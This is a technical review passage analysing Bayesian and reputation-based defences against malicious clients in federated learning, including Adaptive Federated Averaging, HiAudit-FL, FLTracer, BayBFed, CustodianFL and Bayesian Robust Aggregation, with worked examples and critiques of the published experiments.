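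The filter also discounts firm beliefs more than uncertain ones, whereas a fixed factor discounts all beliefs equally. The filter's prediction step preserves about 89% of a small difference in log-odds near even odds, but only 31% near the lower limit of the posterior and 16% near the upper limit. The filter can therefore combine weak evidence over several rounds and still move away from a firm belief quickly.

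With a sliding window, an old alarm stops counting as soon as it leaves the window, so the estimate can fall sharply in a round with no new evidence of safety. A short window reacts quickly but cannot accumulate enough evidence from a weak detector, while a long one mixes rounds from before and after a change.

Bayesian online change-point detection does not need a fixed window, because the server keeps a probability for every possible number of rounds since the last change. In each round, a run has a small probability of ending, and the server uses Bayes' rule to give more weight to the run lengths that best predicted the new evidence. The server can treat the alarm rate within a run as unknown instead of specifying in advance how often an attack sets off the alarm.

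For example, suppose the server has recorded five alarms in 50 rounds and assumes that the alarm rate was constant throughout. It assigns a 2% chance to a change before each new round and treats every alarm rate as equally likely after a change. The probability that the rate has recently changed is 8% after one new alarm, 35% after two in a row and 73% after three. The example filter reacts faster because it already contains the correct alarm rates, and its probability of an attack is 17%, 59% and 89% after the same alarms.

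This method detects any kind of change, including the end of an attack, a software fault or a gradual drift in honest updates, so the server still has to decide which has happened. Its advantage is clearest for attacks of unknown strength or with a typical duration. If attacks typically last ten rounds, the server can treat an attack as more likely to end in its tenth round than in its second, because it tracks the time since the last change. A two-state filter cannot do this. However, the number of possible run lengths grows every round unless the server discards the least likely ones.

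### When a filter forgets a wrong prior

The filter also has to recover from a poor starting probability. Mehta (2026), in *Duality Theory for Filter Stability in Hidden Markov Models*, proves that it does when the starting state's influence on the hidden state eventually disappears and every possible observation has a positive probability in every state. The first condition holds here if attacks can both start and stop. The wrong prior must also allow every state that the correct one allows.

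The running detector meets these conditions. To see why with two states, suppose two servers start from different probabilities and then receive the same evidence. Each observation adds the same amount to both log-odds, so the gap between them stays the same. With $a=0.02$ and $d=0.10$, the prediction step then shrinks the gap by at least 9% in every round, whatever the evidence.

In practice the gap often closes faster. If one server starts with a prior of 0.001 and the other with 0.5, their posteriors after the six rounds of the worked example are 0.27 and 0.37. With static accumulators they would be 0.01 and 0.93, because the gap in log-odds never shrinks. A static accumulator can reach the right answer from a wrong prior only if the threat state never changes and the evidence eventually outweighs the prior.

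Mehta illustrates the need for the second condition with an example by Thomas Kaijser. A hidden state moves around a cycle of four positions. At each step, it stays or advances with equal probability, and the observer learns only whether its position is odd or even. These observations reveal every move but never distinguish position 1 from position 3, so an initial error about which of the two the state started in lasts forever. The problem disappears if observation errors, however rare, make both readings possible at every position. A measured error rate of exactly zero violates the condition, which is another reason to cap the likelihood ratio.

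These results concern a filter with a wrong starting belief but correct transition probabilities, as *How Wrong Can a Good Predictor Be?* (2026) points out. They give no guarantee if $a$ or $d$ is wrong, because the server reuses those values in every round. The beliefs of two servers with the same wrong values would converge, but both could be wrong.

Forgetting also limits how much history the server needs to store. In an example with three hidden states, *Estimate exponential memory decay in Hidden Markov Model and its applications* (2017) finds that about the last 40 observations determine the current probabilities to within a small error, whatever the starting point. Probabilities of 0.001 and 0.5 differ by 6.9 in log-odds, and in the example filter a gap of that size shrinks to less than 0.06 within 50 rounds. So if the operator discovers that a software fault caused some past alarms,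 the server can correct them and recalculate from the last 50 rounds alone.

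## Simulations that keep a belief about each client

Several research groups have trained real models with simulated attackers to test defences that keep a belief about each client. Most of these defences do not account for clients that change their behaviour, so they resemble the static accumulator more than the filter.

### Adaptive Federated Averaging

An early example is Adaptive Federated Averaging, which Muñoz-González and colleagues proposed in 2019. In every round, the server labels each client "good" or "bad" and adds the label to the client's record. It uses the record to weight the client's later updates and to decide whether to block the client permanently.

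To reach the verdicts, the server averages the models that the clients return and computes the cosine similarity between each model and this average. If the mean similarity is below the median, it discards every client whose similarity is more than two standard deviations below the median. If the mean is above the median, it discards every client whose similarity is more than two standard deviations above it, which is meant to catch strong colluding attackers. (The running text prints the opposite inequality here, which would discard most honest clients, but the pseudo-code has the sensible version.) The server repeats the procedure with the remaining clients until it discards nobody, raising the threshold by 0.5 standard deviations on each pass to protect honest clients.

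Suppose seven honest hospitals have a similarity of 0.95 and three malicious ones have a similarity of 0.20. The median is 0.95, the mean 0.725 and the standard deviation 0.34. The threshold is therefore 0.26, and the server discards all three malicious clients. If both groups were perfectly uniform, the first pass would remove any malicious minority, however close it was to the honest group, because the standard deviation would always be less than half the distance between the groups. Real clients vary, which raises the standard deviation. The test therefore becomes weaker as the share of attackers grows. To discard a typical attacker, the server needs the distance between the groups to be at least 2.5 times the spread within them when 10% of clients are malicious, and at least five times when 30% are.

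The belief about a client concerns its rate of good updates. The server describes its uncertainty about this rate with a Beta distribution, a standard distribution for quantities between 0 and 1. In the experiments the prior is Beta(3,3), which acts like three good and three bad verdicts received before training. After $g$ good and $b$ bad verdicts, the expected rate is

$$p = \frac{3+g}{6+g+b} .$$

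A new client has a rate of 0.5, which rises to 0.73 after five good verdicts or falls to 0.27 after five bad ones. When the server averages the models, it multiplies each client's number of examples by this rate. It blocks a client when the rate has more than a 95% probability of being below 0.5.

The weights can also reduce the influence of honest clients with unusual data. Suppose client 9, which holds 5% of the images, receives 12 bad verdicts in 20 rounds, while each of the other nine hospitals receives two. Client 9's expected rate of good verdicts is then 0.42, and the others' is 0.81. Even when the server accepts client 9's update, it gets only 2.7% of the total weight.

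### Results on four datasets

Muñoz-González and colleagues tested the method on MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing), Spambase (emails) and CIFAR-10. They used 10 or 100 clients, 30% of them bad, and repeated each experiment with ten random divisions of the data. Bad clients behaved in one of three ways. "Byzantine" clients added large random numbers to the model, label-flipping clients changed all their labels to zero, and noisy clients trained on distorted inputs.

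The baselines were the plain weighted average, the coordinate-wise median and Multi-Krum, which selects updates by their similarity to the other clients' updates. The next table gives the test errors under label-flipping.

| Dataset and number of clients | Adaptive Federated Averaging | Plain average | Multi-Krum | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 10 | 2.96% | 8.48% | 78.98% | 11.55% |
| MNIST, 100 | 3.98% | 90.20% | 4.62% | 7.32% |
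| CIFAR-10, 10 | 33.14% | 72.75% | 58.33% | 43.99% |
| CIFAR-10, 100 | 37.42% | 80.21% | 77.54% | 63.87% |

Adaptive Federated Averaging had the lowest error in all four cases, and label-flipping raised its error by less than two percentage points over training without bad clients. The most striking contrast, 2.96% against 78.98%, depends on the small number of clients, since Multi-Krum's error on MNIST was only 4.62% with 100 clients. On CIFAR-10, Multi-Krum's error when all clients were honest was already 53% with ten clients and 78% with 100, so most of its error there was not due to the attack.

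Across all 32 combinations of dataset, number of clients and scenario, Adaptive Federated Averaging was significantly better than Multi-Krum in 25 and worse in one. It was better than the median in 20 and worse in two. With 100 clients, the server needed 0.35 seconds per round for Adaptive Federated Averaging, 4.51 for Multi-Krum and 3.68 for the median.

The server blocked every bad client on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and Spambase. Byzantine clients lasted about five rounds on all four datasets before the server blocked them. On CIFAR-10 with ten clients, the server blocked 90% of the label-flipping clients but only 20% of the noisy ones (six of 30 over the ten repetitions). With 100 clients, it blocked 2.7% of the noisy ones (eight of 300).

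These misses did little harm. The error was 31.6% with noisy clients and 31.9% without them, and plain averaging did equally well. The method estimates the quality of a client's updates as judged by the cosine test, so a faulty client whose updates resemble the others can reasonably keep a good record. For the same reason, a low rate does not mean that a client is malicious. The published blocking results cover only bad clients, so they don't include the false-alarm rate an operator would need to calculate a likelihood ratio.

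Two features of the design make the task easier than in practice. Each client received an equal-sized random share of the data, so no honest client had unusual data like client 9's. Bad clients also misbehaved in every round, so the experiments do not show how the server's belief responds when a client's behavior changes.

### Counting without forgetting

The formula can be used to calculate how the estimate responds to a change in the client's rate. Muñoz-González and colleagues call their model a hidden Markov model, which normally allows the rate to change between rounds, but their update has no transition step and only adds the latest verdict to the counts.

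For these counts, the probability that the rate is below one half equals the probability of at least $3+g$ heads in $5+g+b$ tosses of a fair coin. After five straight bad verdicts, this is the chance of at least three heads in ten tosses, or 0.945, just short of 0.95. A sixth bad verdict raises it to 0.967. The paper nevertheless gives five rounds as the minimum and as the average in many experiments, perhaps because of rounding or because the count starts at zero. In one place it states a blocking threshold of 0.5, but then a single bad verdict would be enough to block a client.

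A good record delays blocking much more. *OpenCLAW-Nexus* (2026), which describes training without a central server, adds an ageing factor that acts on the verdict counts the way the forgetting factor acts on log-odds. A factor of 1 gives the plain count. The next table shows how many bad verdicts in a row it takes to block a client with and without ageing. The ageing factor is 0.9, applied in every round to both counts, including the prior.

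| Good verdicts before the attack | Bad verdicts needed, plain count | Bad verdicts needed, with ageing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 6 |
| 10 | 20 | 11 |
| 50 | 69 | 13 |
| 200 | 235 | 13 |

With plain counts, a client that behaves well for 50 rounds can send 69 detectably bad updates before the server blocks it. With ageing, the number levels off at 13, however long the client has behaved well. Ageing does not change how quickly the server blocks a client that is bad from the start, which is the only case in the 2019 experiments.

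Ageing also preserves the distinction between new clients and clients with mixed records. A new client and one with 20 good and 20 bad verdicts both have an expected rate of 0.5, but the second client's rate is much less uncertain. *OpenCLAW-Nexus* measures this uncertainty as one divided by the sum of the two Beta counts. Under plain counting, this gives 1/6 for the new client and 1/46 for the other. With an ageing factor of 0.9, the sum settles at 10, so the uncertainty levels off at 1/10 instead of continuing to fall.

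Neither version blocks a client that repeatedly sends three honest updates followed by two harmful ones. At most 40% of its verdicts are bad, so its expected rate settles near 0.6. With ageing, the weighted share of bad verdicts rises after each pair of harmful updates, but only to about 46%. Under the plain count, the server would keep this malicious client but would typically block Client 9, an honest hospital that gets bad verdicts in 60% of rounds, after about 75 rounds.

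The slow reaction is less dangerous than it looks because the server discards each bad update in the same round, even before it blocks the client. Against attacks that the cosine test catches, the record mainly reduces communication. For example, blocking 30% of clients after five of 100 rounds cuts traffic by 28.5%. The rival methods have neither the cosine test nor the record, so the comparison does not show how much the record contributes to accuracy.

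A client's record matters more when the cosine test misses an attack, but the record is then based on wrong verdicts. In *BayBFed*, Kumari, Rieger and colleagues (2023) tested Adaptive Federated Averaging against a backdoor attack in which malicious clients train their updates to look normal. The backdoor failed on CIFAR-10 but worked on 100% of triggered inputs in a word-prediction model and in a model of network traffic. The traffic model's accuracy on ordinary inputs also fell from 100% to 87.4%. If the cosine test accepts 50 poisoned updates from a client, the client's expected rate rises to 0.95, so the record increases the attacker's influence. Muñoz-González and colleagues had themselves named backdoors as a possible weakness.

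*Robust Reputation-Driven Crowdsourced Federated Learning* (2026), a later comparison, computes clients' reputations from the verdicts of different detectors. Its results suggest that the reliability of the reputations depends on the detector. With Multi-Krum, the final reputations of honest and malicious clients differed by about 0.68, and malicious clients ended near zero. With AutoDFL, malicious clients kept reputations of up to 0.85 when they planted stealthy backdoors and the honest clients' data differed from client to client.

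### A probability for every set of malicious clients

HiAudit-FL, the audit system of Su and colleagues, keeps a probability $\varphi_j$ for every possible set $j$ of malicious clients, including the empty one. After a round of cheap audits, each wrong with probability $q$, the update is

$$\varphi_j' = \frac{\varphi_j\,\vartheta_j}{\sum_k \varphi_k\,\vartheta_k} .$$

Here $\vartheta_j$ is the probability of the audit results if set $j$ is the true one. It contains a factor of $1-q$ for each audit that agrees with the set and a factor of $q$ for each that disagrees.

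Suppose there are five clients, $q=0.2$, and all 32 possible sets of malicious clients are equally probable at first. The server audits clients 4 and 5 and gets the answers "honest" and "malicious". The eight sets that contain client 5 but not client 4 now have a probability of 0.08 each. The eight that contain client 4 but not client 5 have 0.005 each, and the other 16 have 0.02 each. The probability that client 5 is malicious has risen to 0.80, but no single set is probable yet.

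The server pauses training for the thorough audit once one set exceeds a threshold, which is 0.8 in the training runs. The clients then have to hand over the parameters from their training so that the server can repeat the work and check it. The audit is based on a method that also requires the original training data, and sharing that data gives up much of the privacy that federated training is supposed to provide.

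If every audit result is correct, two audits of each client raise the probability of the true set to 0.74, and three raise it to 0.93. The server can reach 0.8 with as few as 12 audits by auditing three clients twice and two clients three times. These figures assume that errors in repeated audits of the same client are independent. With $q=0.2$, the majority result of three audits is correct in 89.6% of cases. Su and colleagues overstate the accuracy of $k$ audits as $1-q^k$, which gives 99.2% in this case. The posterior above does not use this formula.

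In the simulations, one to four of the five clients were malicious. A reinforcement-learning algorithm chose which clients to audit, and its reward rose with the certainty of the belief and fell with the number of audits. Su and colleagues compared it with two other learning algorithms and with random selection, running 100 tests for each number of malicious clients. A misjudgment meant that the server excluded an honest client or kept a malicious one.

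| Method | 1 malicious | 2 malicious | 3 malicious | 4 malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiAudit-FL's selection | 5% | 8% | 9% | 6% |
| Soft actor-critic | 13% | 9% | 9% | 13% |
| Recurrent Q-network | 12% | 13% | 11% | 6% |
| Random selection | 11% | 13% | 12% | 12% |

With 100 tests per cell, most of the individual differences could be due to chance. Averaged over all four columns, the misjudgment rate is 7% for HiAudit-FL's selection and 12% for random selection, and this difference is probably real. The thorough audit made a larger difference, since the misjudgment rate was 35% to 40% with only the less thorough audits.

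That last result is hard to reconcile with the method's probabilities. A server that stops only when it is at least 80% sure of one set should be wrong at most 20% of the time if its probabilities are calibrated. The comparison may have used a different stopping rule or a poor value of $q$. The printed text omits the value of $q$, so readers cannot check this.

Compared with thorough audits of every client, HiAudit-FL reduced the total cost by 53% with one malicious client, 32.5% with two and 12% with three. With four, auditing every client thoroughly had a slightly lower total cost than HiAudit-FL. The total cost includes losses from malicious clients that remain in the system, so HiAudit-FL also reduced it by 6% to 36% compared with less thorough audits alone.

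Choosing the quick audits carefully can explain little of this saving. A quick audit takes 100 to 200 processor cycles in the simulation, while a thorough audit of one client with 100 examples takes one to four million. Twelve quick audits therefore use at most 0.24% as many cycles as one thorough audit. In this setting, the server could give all five clients a quick audit in every round until it is sure. The saving must come mainly from avoiding thorough audits and removing malicious clients sooner.

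The simulations also do not use the main advantage of tracking sets, which is that the prior can represent collusion. If all 32 sets are equally probable at first and audit errors are independent, the probability of each set is always the product of five separate client probabilities, so the server could have stored five numbers instead of 32 and reached the same conclusions. Before the first audit, this prior also gives a 97% chance that at least one client is malicious. Every test included a malicious client, so the results do not show how often the server would recognise a system without one.

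The assumption that clients never switch between honest and malicious makes the belief slow to react if one does. With $q=0.2$, five "honest" results reduce the odds that a client is malicious by a factor of 1,024. If the client then starts to attack, the server needs five "malicious" results to return to its starting belief. The general update includes transition probabilities, but Su and colleagues set the probability of any change to zero.

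### A learned controller with weak evidence

Palit also leaves out transitions in a defence from 2025 that learns how to adjust the server's trust in each client. The server measures three things about each update: its direction relative to the global model, its length relative to the median, and its effect on accuracy for a small set of test examples. From these signals it updates a belief about each client,

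$$b_i^t \propto P(o_i^t\mid s_i)\,b_i^{t-1} ,$$

where $o_i^t$ stands for the signals from client $i$ in round $t$ and $s_i$ for its state, benign or malicious. A Q-network, a neural network that estimates the long-run reward of each action, then decides whether to raise, lower or keep the client's trust score.

Each round multiplies the trust score by $1-0.3A+0.2C$, where $A$ measures how anomalous the update is and $C$ how much it contributes. If both lie between 0 and 1, three completely anomalous updates with no contribution reduce a score of 1 to 0.34, and six good updates restore it. The trust scores therefore have a short memory that the belief lacks. The printed formula for the score does not include the belief, so it is unclear how much the Bayesian part of the defence influences the weights.

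In the main experiment, ten clients trained a model on CIFAR-10 for 50 rounds, with five taking part in each round. One in five clients was malicious and attempted a backdoor attack. Palit compared the Q-network with three other ways of choosing actions and ran each with five random seeds. The ROC-AUC in the next table is the probability that a detector ranks a random malicious client as more suspicious than a random honest one, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

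| Controller | Accuracy | Backdoor success | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-network | 61.5% | 41% | 0.53 |
| Linear Q-learning | 16.0% | 30% | 0.57 |
| Policy gradient | 15.9% | 27% | 0.51 |
| Random actions | 16.3% | 36% | 0.51 |

Only the Q-network produced a useful model. The other three had lower backdoor success, but their models had barely learned to classify images. None of the four is a plain average or a median, so the comparison does not show whether the defence reduced backdoor success below what it would have been with an ordinary server.

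A ROC-AUC of 0.53 is weak evidence that the system can recognise malicious clients. The standard deviation between seeds was 0.046, so the standard error of the mean is about 0.02 and the result could easily be chance. The expected calibration error, which measures the average gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, was about 0.09 for all four controllers, but good calibration does not show that the system can recognise attackers. If a fifth of the clients are malicious, a server could assign every client a probability of 20% and be almost perfectly calibrated without identifying any attackers.

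The round-by-round results of a separate baseline run with the Q-network are more revealing.

| Round | Accuracy | Backdoor success | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19% | 1% | 0.73 |
| 10 | 42% | 20% | 0.63 |
| 20 | 54% | 19% | 0.52 |
| 30 | 57% | 26% | 0.51 |
| 40 | 58% | 39% | 0.47 |
| 50 | 62% | 43% | 0.50 |

As training went on, the backdoor grew stronger and the server's ROC-AUC for recognising malicious clients fell from 0.73 to about 0.5, although the early values varied widely between seeds. If the server had been accumulating useful evidence, the ROC-AUC should have risen. Palit reports that the beliefs about different clients separated early and then stabilised, but this can happen even when the beliefs identify the wrong clients as malicious.

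The experiment's design may partly explain the decline. According to the appendix, the simulation reassigns the malicious role in each round, based on a vulnerability score. If the role moves from one client to another, old evidence about a client is a poor guide to its present state, and a belief that does not allow for such changes becomes misleading. The appendix also mentions mild smoothing of the beliefs, which might weaken this effect but evidently did not prevent the decline.

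Palit also tested the defence with fewer signals to imitate secure aggregation. Backdoor success rose from 42.8% to 45.4% without the accuracy signal, and to 47.0% with direction alone. In both cases the ROC-AUC fell from 0.55 to 0.48, while the model's accuracy stayed at about 62%. With five seeds and standard deviations of four to six points, the increases in backdoor success could be due to chance. The stable accuracy doesn't show that detection worked, since a backdoor hardly affects accuracy.

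Even the version that uses only direction needs each client's individual update, which secure aggregation hides. The server would also have trouble training the Q-network during real use, because the reward depends on the backdoor's success rate and on whether the server reduced trust in the right clients. The server knows neither unless it planted the attack itself. An operator would have to train the controller in simulation and hope that real attacks resemble the simulated ones.

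Differences between clients' data made the backdoor more successful. Palit varied these differences with a Dirichlet parameter, for which a low value gives clients very different mixtures of classes. Raising the parameter from 0.1 to 5.0 reduced backdoor success from 61% to 44% and increased accuracy from 46% to 67%. The ROC-AUC stayed between 0.51 and 0.58 and was highest at 0.1, where the backdoor did the most damage, so better ranking of clients did not lead to better protection.

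### Predicting a client's behaviour

A change in a client's behaviour can itself be evidence of an attack. *FLTracer* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) looks for such changes with a method based on the Kalman filter, which predicts and corrects estimates of quantities that vary continuously. The state describes how far the features in each layer of a client's model lie from that client's earlier pattern. The server predicts these distances for the next round and treats the client as suspicious if the actual distances are very different.

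This check applies to clients that already look unusual compared with others in the same round. It should protect a hospital like client 9, whose updates are predictable because its data are unusual in every round. A client that trains normally for 200 rounds and then plants a backdoor should stand out. Its long good record would protect it from being blocked in Adaptive Federated Averaging, but in FLTracer that record helps the server notice the change.

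FLTracer does not keep a probability that a client is malicious. The server flags clients for the current round only, so a client flagged by mistake can take part again in the next. The published equations include the prediction step but omit the correction step. The server fits these equations to three rounds of data per client. For a network with 17 convolutional layers, two of their matrices alone contain 578 numbers, far too many to estimate reliably from three rounds.

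Zhang and colleagues combined this check with comparisons of clients' parameter signs, parameter rank order and final model layer. Against backdoors, FLTracer flagged 99.1% of malicious clients on average and 2.3% of honest ones. Against attacks meant to lower accuracy, the rates were 95.2% and 3.0%. The likelihood ratio for a flag is therefore about 43 for backdoors and 32 for attacks on accuracy. It varies with the attack, as it did in the SafeFL comparison. For label-flipping on CIFAR-10 with one network, FLTracer flagged only 67.5% of malicious clients and 7.8% of honest ones, a ratio of about 9.

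The published tables contradict each other on one result. For a simple backdoor on CIFAR-10, one table gives false-positive rates of 2.33% for FLTracer and 0.22% for its rival DnC, while another swaps the two values. The averages would hardly change whichever table is right, but it is uncertain which method had the lower rate in that test.

One experiment tested gradual change in the clients' data. Clients learned to recognise objects in driving images, at first only from daytime pictures. In round 200 they added pictures taken at dusk, and the attackers began to plant a backdoor. In round 300 the clients added pictures taken at night. FLTracer kept the backdoor out of the model, which performed about as well on ordinary images as a model trained without an attack. The server did this by updating its description of the data in every round for clients it classified as honest.

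The method assumes that honest data change slowly and attackers change suddenly. Zhang and colleagues accept that the server will exclude honest clients whose data change abruptly, such as a hospital where a software fault inverts the images. In the driving experiment, the backdoor started all at once, so the experiment does not cover an attacker who strengthens the attack gradually.

BayBFed, by Kumari and colleagues, keeps a posterior for each client that describes the weights in its updates, not its honesty. The server combines this posterior with the direction and length of the client's update, then measures how much the resulting distribution differs from those of existing groups of updates. It treats updates with unusually large differences as malicious.

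The update formula treats the weights as Bernoulli draws, which can only be 0 or 1, although a network's weights can take any value. As printed, the formula also gives later rounds almost no influence. It divides the average of the new weights by the posterior's concentration, which grows every round by $l$, the number of weights in each update. For a network with a million weights, each round from the second onwards therefore contributes less than a millionth of the average weight. If the code follows the printed formula, BayBFed's success must come mostly from the other measurements.

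Kumari and colleagues report that in three main scenarios, BayBFed correctly classified every malicious and honest update and the backdoor never worked. It did less well against a backdoor that uses rare but natural inputs, reducing backdoor success from 33% to 4% but also lowering accuracy on ordinary images from 88% to 83%. When attackers concentrated entirely on evading detection, BayBFed missed all ten attackers and wrongly flagged three of 20 honest clients. The backdoor still failed because evading detection had weakened it too much.

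The server keeps updates only from clients whose difference from the groups is below that round's average. In the main tests, 20% to 50% of clients are malicious, and their large values raise the average enough for all honest clients to fall below it. In a round without an attack, some honest clients must be above the average unless all have the same value. The server would therefore discard honest updates in nearly every such round, so a discarded update would be almost no evidence that an attack is under way.

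## Simulations that ask each round whether an attack is present

Most defences that evaluate individual clients filter updates in every round, whether or not there is an attack. In a few other designs, the server first checks the round as a whole and changes its aggregation rule only if the round looks abnormal. This is close to estimating the threat state, but none of these servers computes a probability of attack and carries it into the next round.

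### CustodianFL

*Kick Bad Guys Out!* (Han, Wu and colleagues, 2023) proposes a two-stage defence called CustodianFL. In the first stage, the server computes the cosine similarity of each client's model to the last global model and to the client's own previous model. If any similarity is below a threshold $\gamma$, the server runs the second stage. Otherwise it averages all the models as usual. The second stage always runs in the first round, when the server has nothing to compare the models with.

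In the second stage, the server measures how far each client's model lies from the previous global model and discards every client whose distance is more than $\lambda$ standard deviations above the mean. Both stages use only the network's second-to-last layer, which saves time. The server also produces a cryptographic proof that it ran the checks correctly. For the smallest network, the proof takes 12 seconds for the first stage and 21 for the second, so skipping the second stage saves most of the proof time.

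Han and colleagues describe the second stage as an application of the three-sigma rule, which discards values more than three standard deviations from the mean. With ten clients, that rule could never discard a client for being too far above the mean, because one value among ten can lie at most 2.85 standard deviations above it. In the experiments, a threshold of $\lambda=0.5$ standard deviations above the mean worked best. If six honest clients have a distance of 1 and four malicious ones a distance of 5, the mean is 2.6 and the standard deviation is 2.07. The threshold is then 3.6, so the server discards all four malicious clients. At three standard deviations, the threshold would be 8.8 and the server would keep all four.

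The low threshold is a problem when there is no attacker. If the distances of honest clients follow a normal distribution, about 31% of them lie more than half a standard deviation above the mean. The server would discard all of these whenever the first stage raised a false alarm, so the first stage's error rates matter.

Han and colleagues tested the first stage with ten clients, four of them malicious. At $\gamma=0.5$, its success rate was at least 93% for every attack and close to 100% for attacks that sent random or zero weights. They do not report detections and false alarms separately. If every round of the test contained an attack, the success rate is a detection rate and does not measure how often the first stage raises false alarms in rounds without an attack.

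False alarms probably become more common as the number of clients grows, because a single low similarity is enough to start the second stage. If each honest client falls below the threshold in 1% of rounds, independently of the others, the second stage runs in about 10% of rounds without an attack when there are ten clients, and in about 63% when there are 100. Han and colleagues tested up to 100 clients, but they measured the trained model's accuracy, not the frequency of false alarms.

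A threshold of 0.5 may also miss subtle attacks. It corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees between two models, and an update cannot turn the global model that far, whatever the update's direction, unless it is at least 87% as long as the model. A sign-flipped update of ordinary size would therefore pass the comparison with the global model. The experiments started from untrained models, whose weights may change a lot in one round, and most of the attacks replaced or overwrote the client's whole model.

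The most relevant experiments mix rounds with and without attacks. Han and colleagues tested CustodianFL over 100 training rounds, with attacks in 10, 40, 70 or all of them. The model's accuracy stayed close to its level without an attack, and in the test with 40 attack rounds it was higher than under five other defences. This is good evidence that CustodianFL protects the model when these attacks are intermittent. It is weaker evidence that the first stage helps, since a server that ran the second stage in every round might have done equally well.

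An attacker who knows the last global model can imitate it. For this case, Han and colleagues have the server instead estimate the reference model from the current round, by averaging the half of the models that lie closest to their neighbours. This version no longer compares rounds, so evidence of an attack does not build up over successive rounds.

### A posterior in place of the gate

The server could feed the first stage's result into the two-state filter as evidence. Han and colleagues did not test this, and the following figures are this report's own calculations. Suppose the first stage raises an alarm in 93% of attack rounds and in 10% of quiet rounds (the 10% is an invented value). An alarm then has a likelihood ratio of 9.3, and the absence of an alarm has a ratio of 0.078. With $a=0.02$ and $d=0.10$, the first alarm after a long quiet period raises the probability of attack to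 0.17, a second consecutive alarm raises it to 0.65, and a third to 0.93.

The next table compares the original gate with two versions of the filter, which run the second stage when the posterior exceeds 0.1 and 0.5, respectively. The attack lasts ten rounds and begins after a long quiet period.

| Rule for running the second stage | Share of quiet rounds in which it runs | Attack rounds in which it runs |
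|---|---|---|
| Any alarm | 10% | 9.3 of 10 |
| Posterior above 0.1 | 11% | 9.8 of 10 |
| Posterior above 0.5 | 1.1% | 8.3 of 10 |

At a threshold of 0.1, the filter behaves almost like the gate, except that the second stage usually stays on when the first stage misses a single round in the middle of an attack. At 0.5, unnecessary activations fall by about 90%. If each unnecessary activation discards 31% of honest updates, the average loss in quiet rounds falls from 3.1% of updates to 0.3%. But the server nearly always leaves the first round of an attack undefended, which could be enough for a one-shot backdoor.

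The posterior therefore gives the operator a choice that the gate does not, and the right choice depends on how harmful each of the two errors is, as in the earlier threshold formula. But the posterior does not correct a bad alarm. If a hospital like client 9 had a similarity below 0.5 in every round, the gate would always be open and the estimated probability of an attack would settle near 1. The server could reduce this problem by comparing the number of clients below the threshold with the usual number, instead of reacting to any single client.

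### Bayesian Robust Aggregation

CustodianFL makes a yes-or-no decision about the round. Karakulev, Zafar and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning*, instead average over the possible sets of compromised clients. They start from a search for the most compact group of models. If $M$ of $K$ clients are malicious, the server looks for the $K-M$ models with the smallest total squared distance from their own mean and uses that mean as the new global model. With nine malicious clients among 20, the server would have to check 167,960 groups, and it does not know $M$.

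Karakulev and colleagues avoid the search by assigning every client the same prior probability $\varepsilon$ of being compromised. If a client is honest, its model $w_k$ has a likelihood $p_k$, given by a normal distribution around the mean $\bar w$. If it is compromised, its model counts as a factor of 1, whatever it looks like. Averaged over all possible sets of compromised clients, the likelihood is

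$$\prod_{k=1}^{K}\bigl[(1-\varepsilon)\,p_k+\varepsilon\bigr].$$

The average has only $K$ factors because the prior treats clients as independent. This makes the method fast, but it cannot represent an attacker who controls a particular group of clients. To find a good value of $\bar w$, the server repeats three steps until the results stop changing:

1. It computes each client's probability of being honest,
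$$\pi_k=\left(1+\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}\cdot\frac{1}{p_k}\right)^{-1}.$$
2. It computes a new mean and a new variance, weighting each client by $\pi_k$.
3. It sets $\varepsilon$ to one minus the average of the $\pi_k$.

The third step estimates the prior from the same round's data, a technique called empirical Bayes, so the operator does not have to specify how many clients are compromised.

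In this example, the ten hospitals have equal weights. Clients 1 to 8 return +0.10, the honest client 9 returns +0.40, and client 10 attacks with −0.50. The plain average is 0.07. The next table shows the clients' probabilities of being honest after each pass, starting from $\varepsilon=0.1$.

| Pass | Clients 1–8 | Client 9 | Client 10 | New average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.30 | 0.108 |
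| 2 | 0.95 | 0.71 | 0.003 | 0.125 |
| 3 | 0.96 | 0.10 | below 0.001 | 0.104 |
| 4 | 0.98 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 | 0.100 |

The method removes the attacker in two passes and the honest hospital in four. Each removal lowers the variance, which makes the next most distant client look less plausible. The eight typical hospitals in this example are identical, which exaggerates the effect, but the "probability of being honest" clearly measures how typical a model is.

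The printed algorithm has two further problems. First, it starts with every $\pi_k$ equal to 1, which makes $\varepsilon$ zero. The formula then returns 1 for every client again, and the server keeps computing the plain average, so the code behind the results must start differently. Second, $p_k$ is a density, so its value depends on the scale of the model's weights. With $\varepsilon=0.2$, a client exactly one standard deviation from the mean gets a 91% probability of being honest if the standard deviation is 0.1, and a 9% probability if it is 10. The values may still separate clients well, but a server could not treat them as calibrated probabilities without measuring their error rates.

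### Tests with a changing number of attackers

Karakulev and colleagues illustrate the method with ten clients that train for 25 rounds to classify pictures of clothing. The malicious clients flip the signs of their updates in some rounds and behave honestly in others, so the number of attackers changes. The estimated probabilities follow these changes, and the final model is accurate, whereas plain averaging fails. The results come from a single run, shown in a figure without error rates for the estimates.

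The main experiments used 20 clients and ran for 100 or 200 rounds. In one configuration, up to nine clients alternated between attacking and behaving honestly. The next table compares this configuration's results on CIFAR-10 with those for eight clients that attacked in every round. It shows both results where the two tested ways of dividing the data gave different ones.

| Rule | Accuracy, sign-flipping, constant | Accuracy, sign-flipping, alternating | Backdoor success, constant | Backdoor success, alternating |
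|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 10% | 13% | 100% | 100% |
| Median | 64–65% | 88% | 100% | 97% |
| Geometric median | 74–78% | 88% | 96% | 30% |
| Multi-Krum | 88% | 89% | 8% | 8% |
| Bayesian Robust Aggregation | 88% | 89–90% | 8% | 8% |

The alternating attack was easier to defend against than the constant one. Under sign-flipping, every robust rule reached at least 88%, although Karakulev and colleagues write that most defences fail against the alternating attack. The median scored more than 20 percentage points higher than under the constant attack, presumably because the model recovers in rounds with few attackers. The rules differed clearly only in the backdoor results. Multi-Krum did as well as the Bayesian method, but the experimenters supplied the number of updates it could safely keep.

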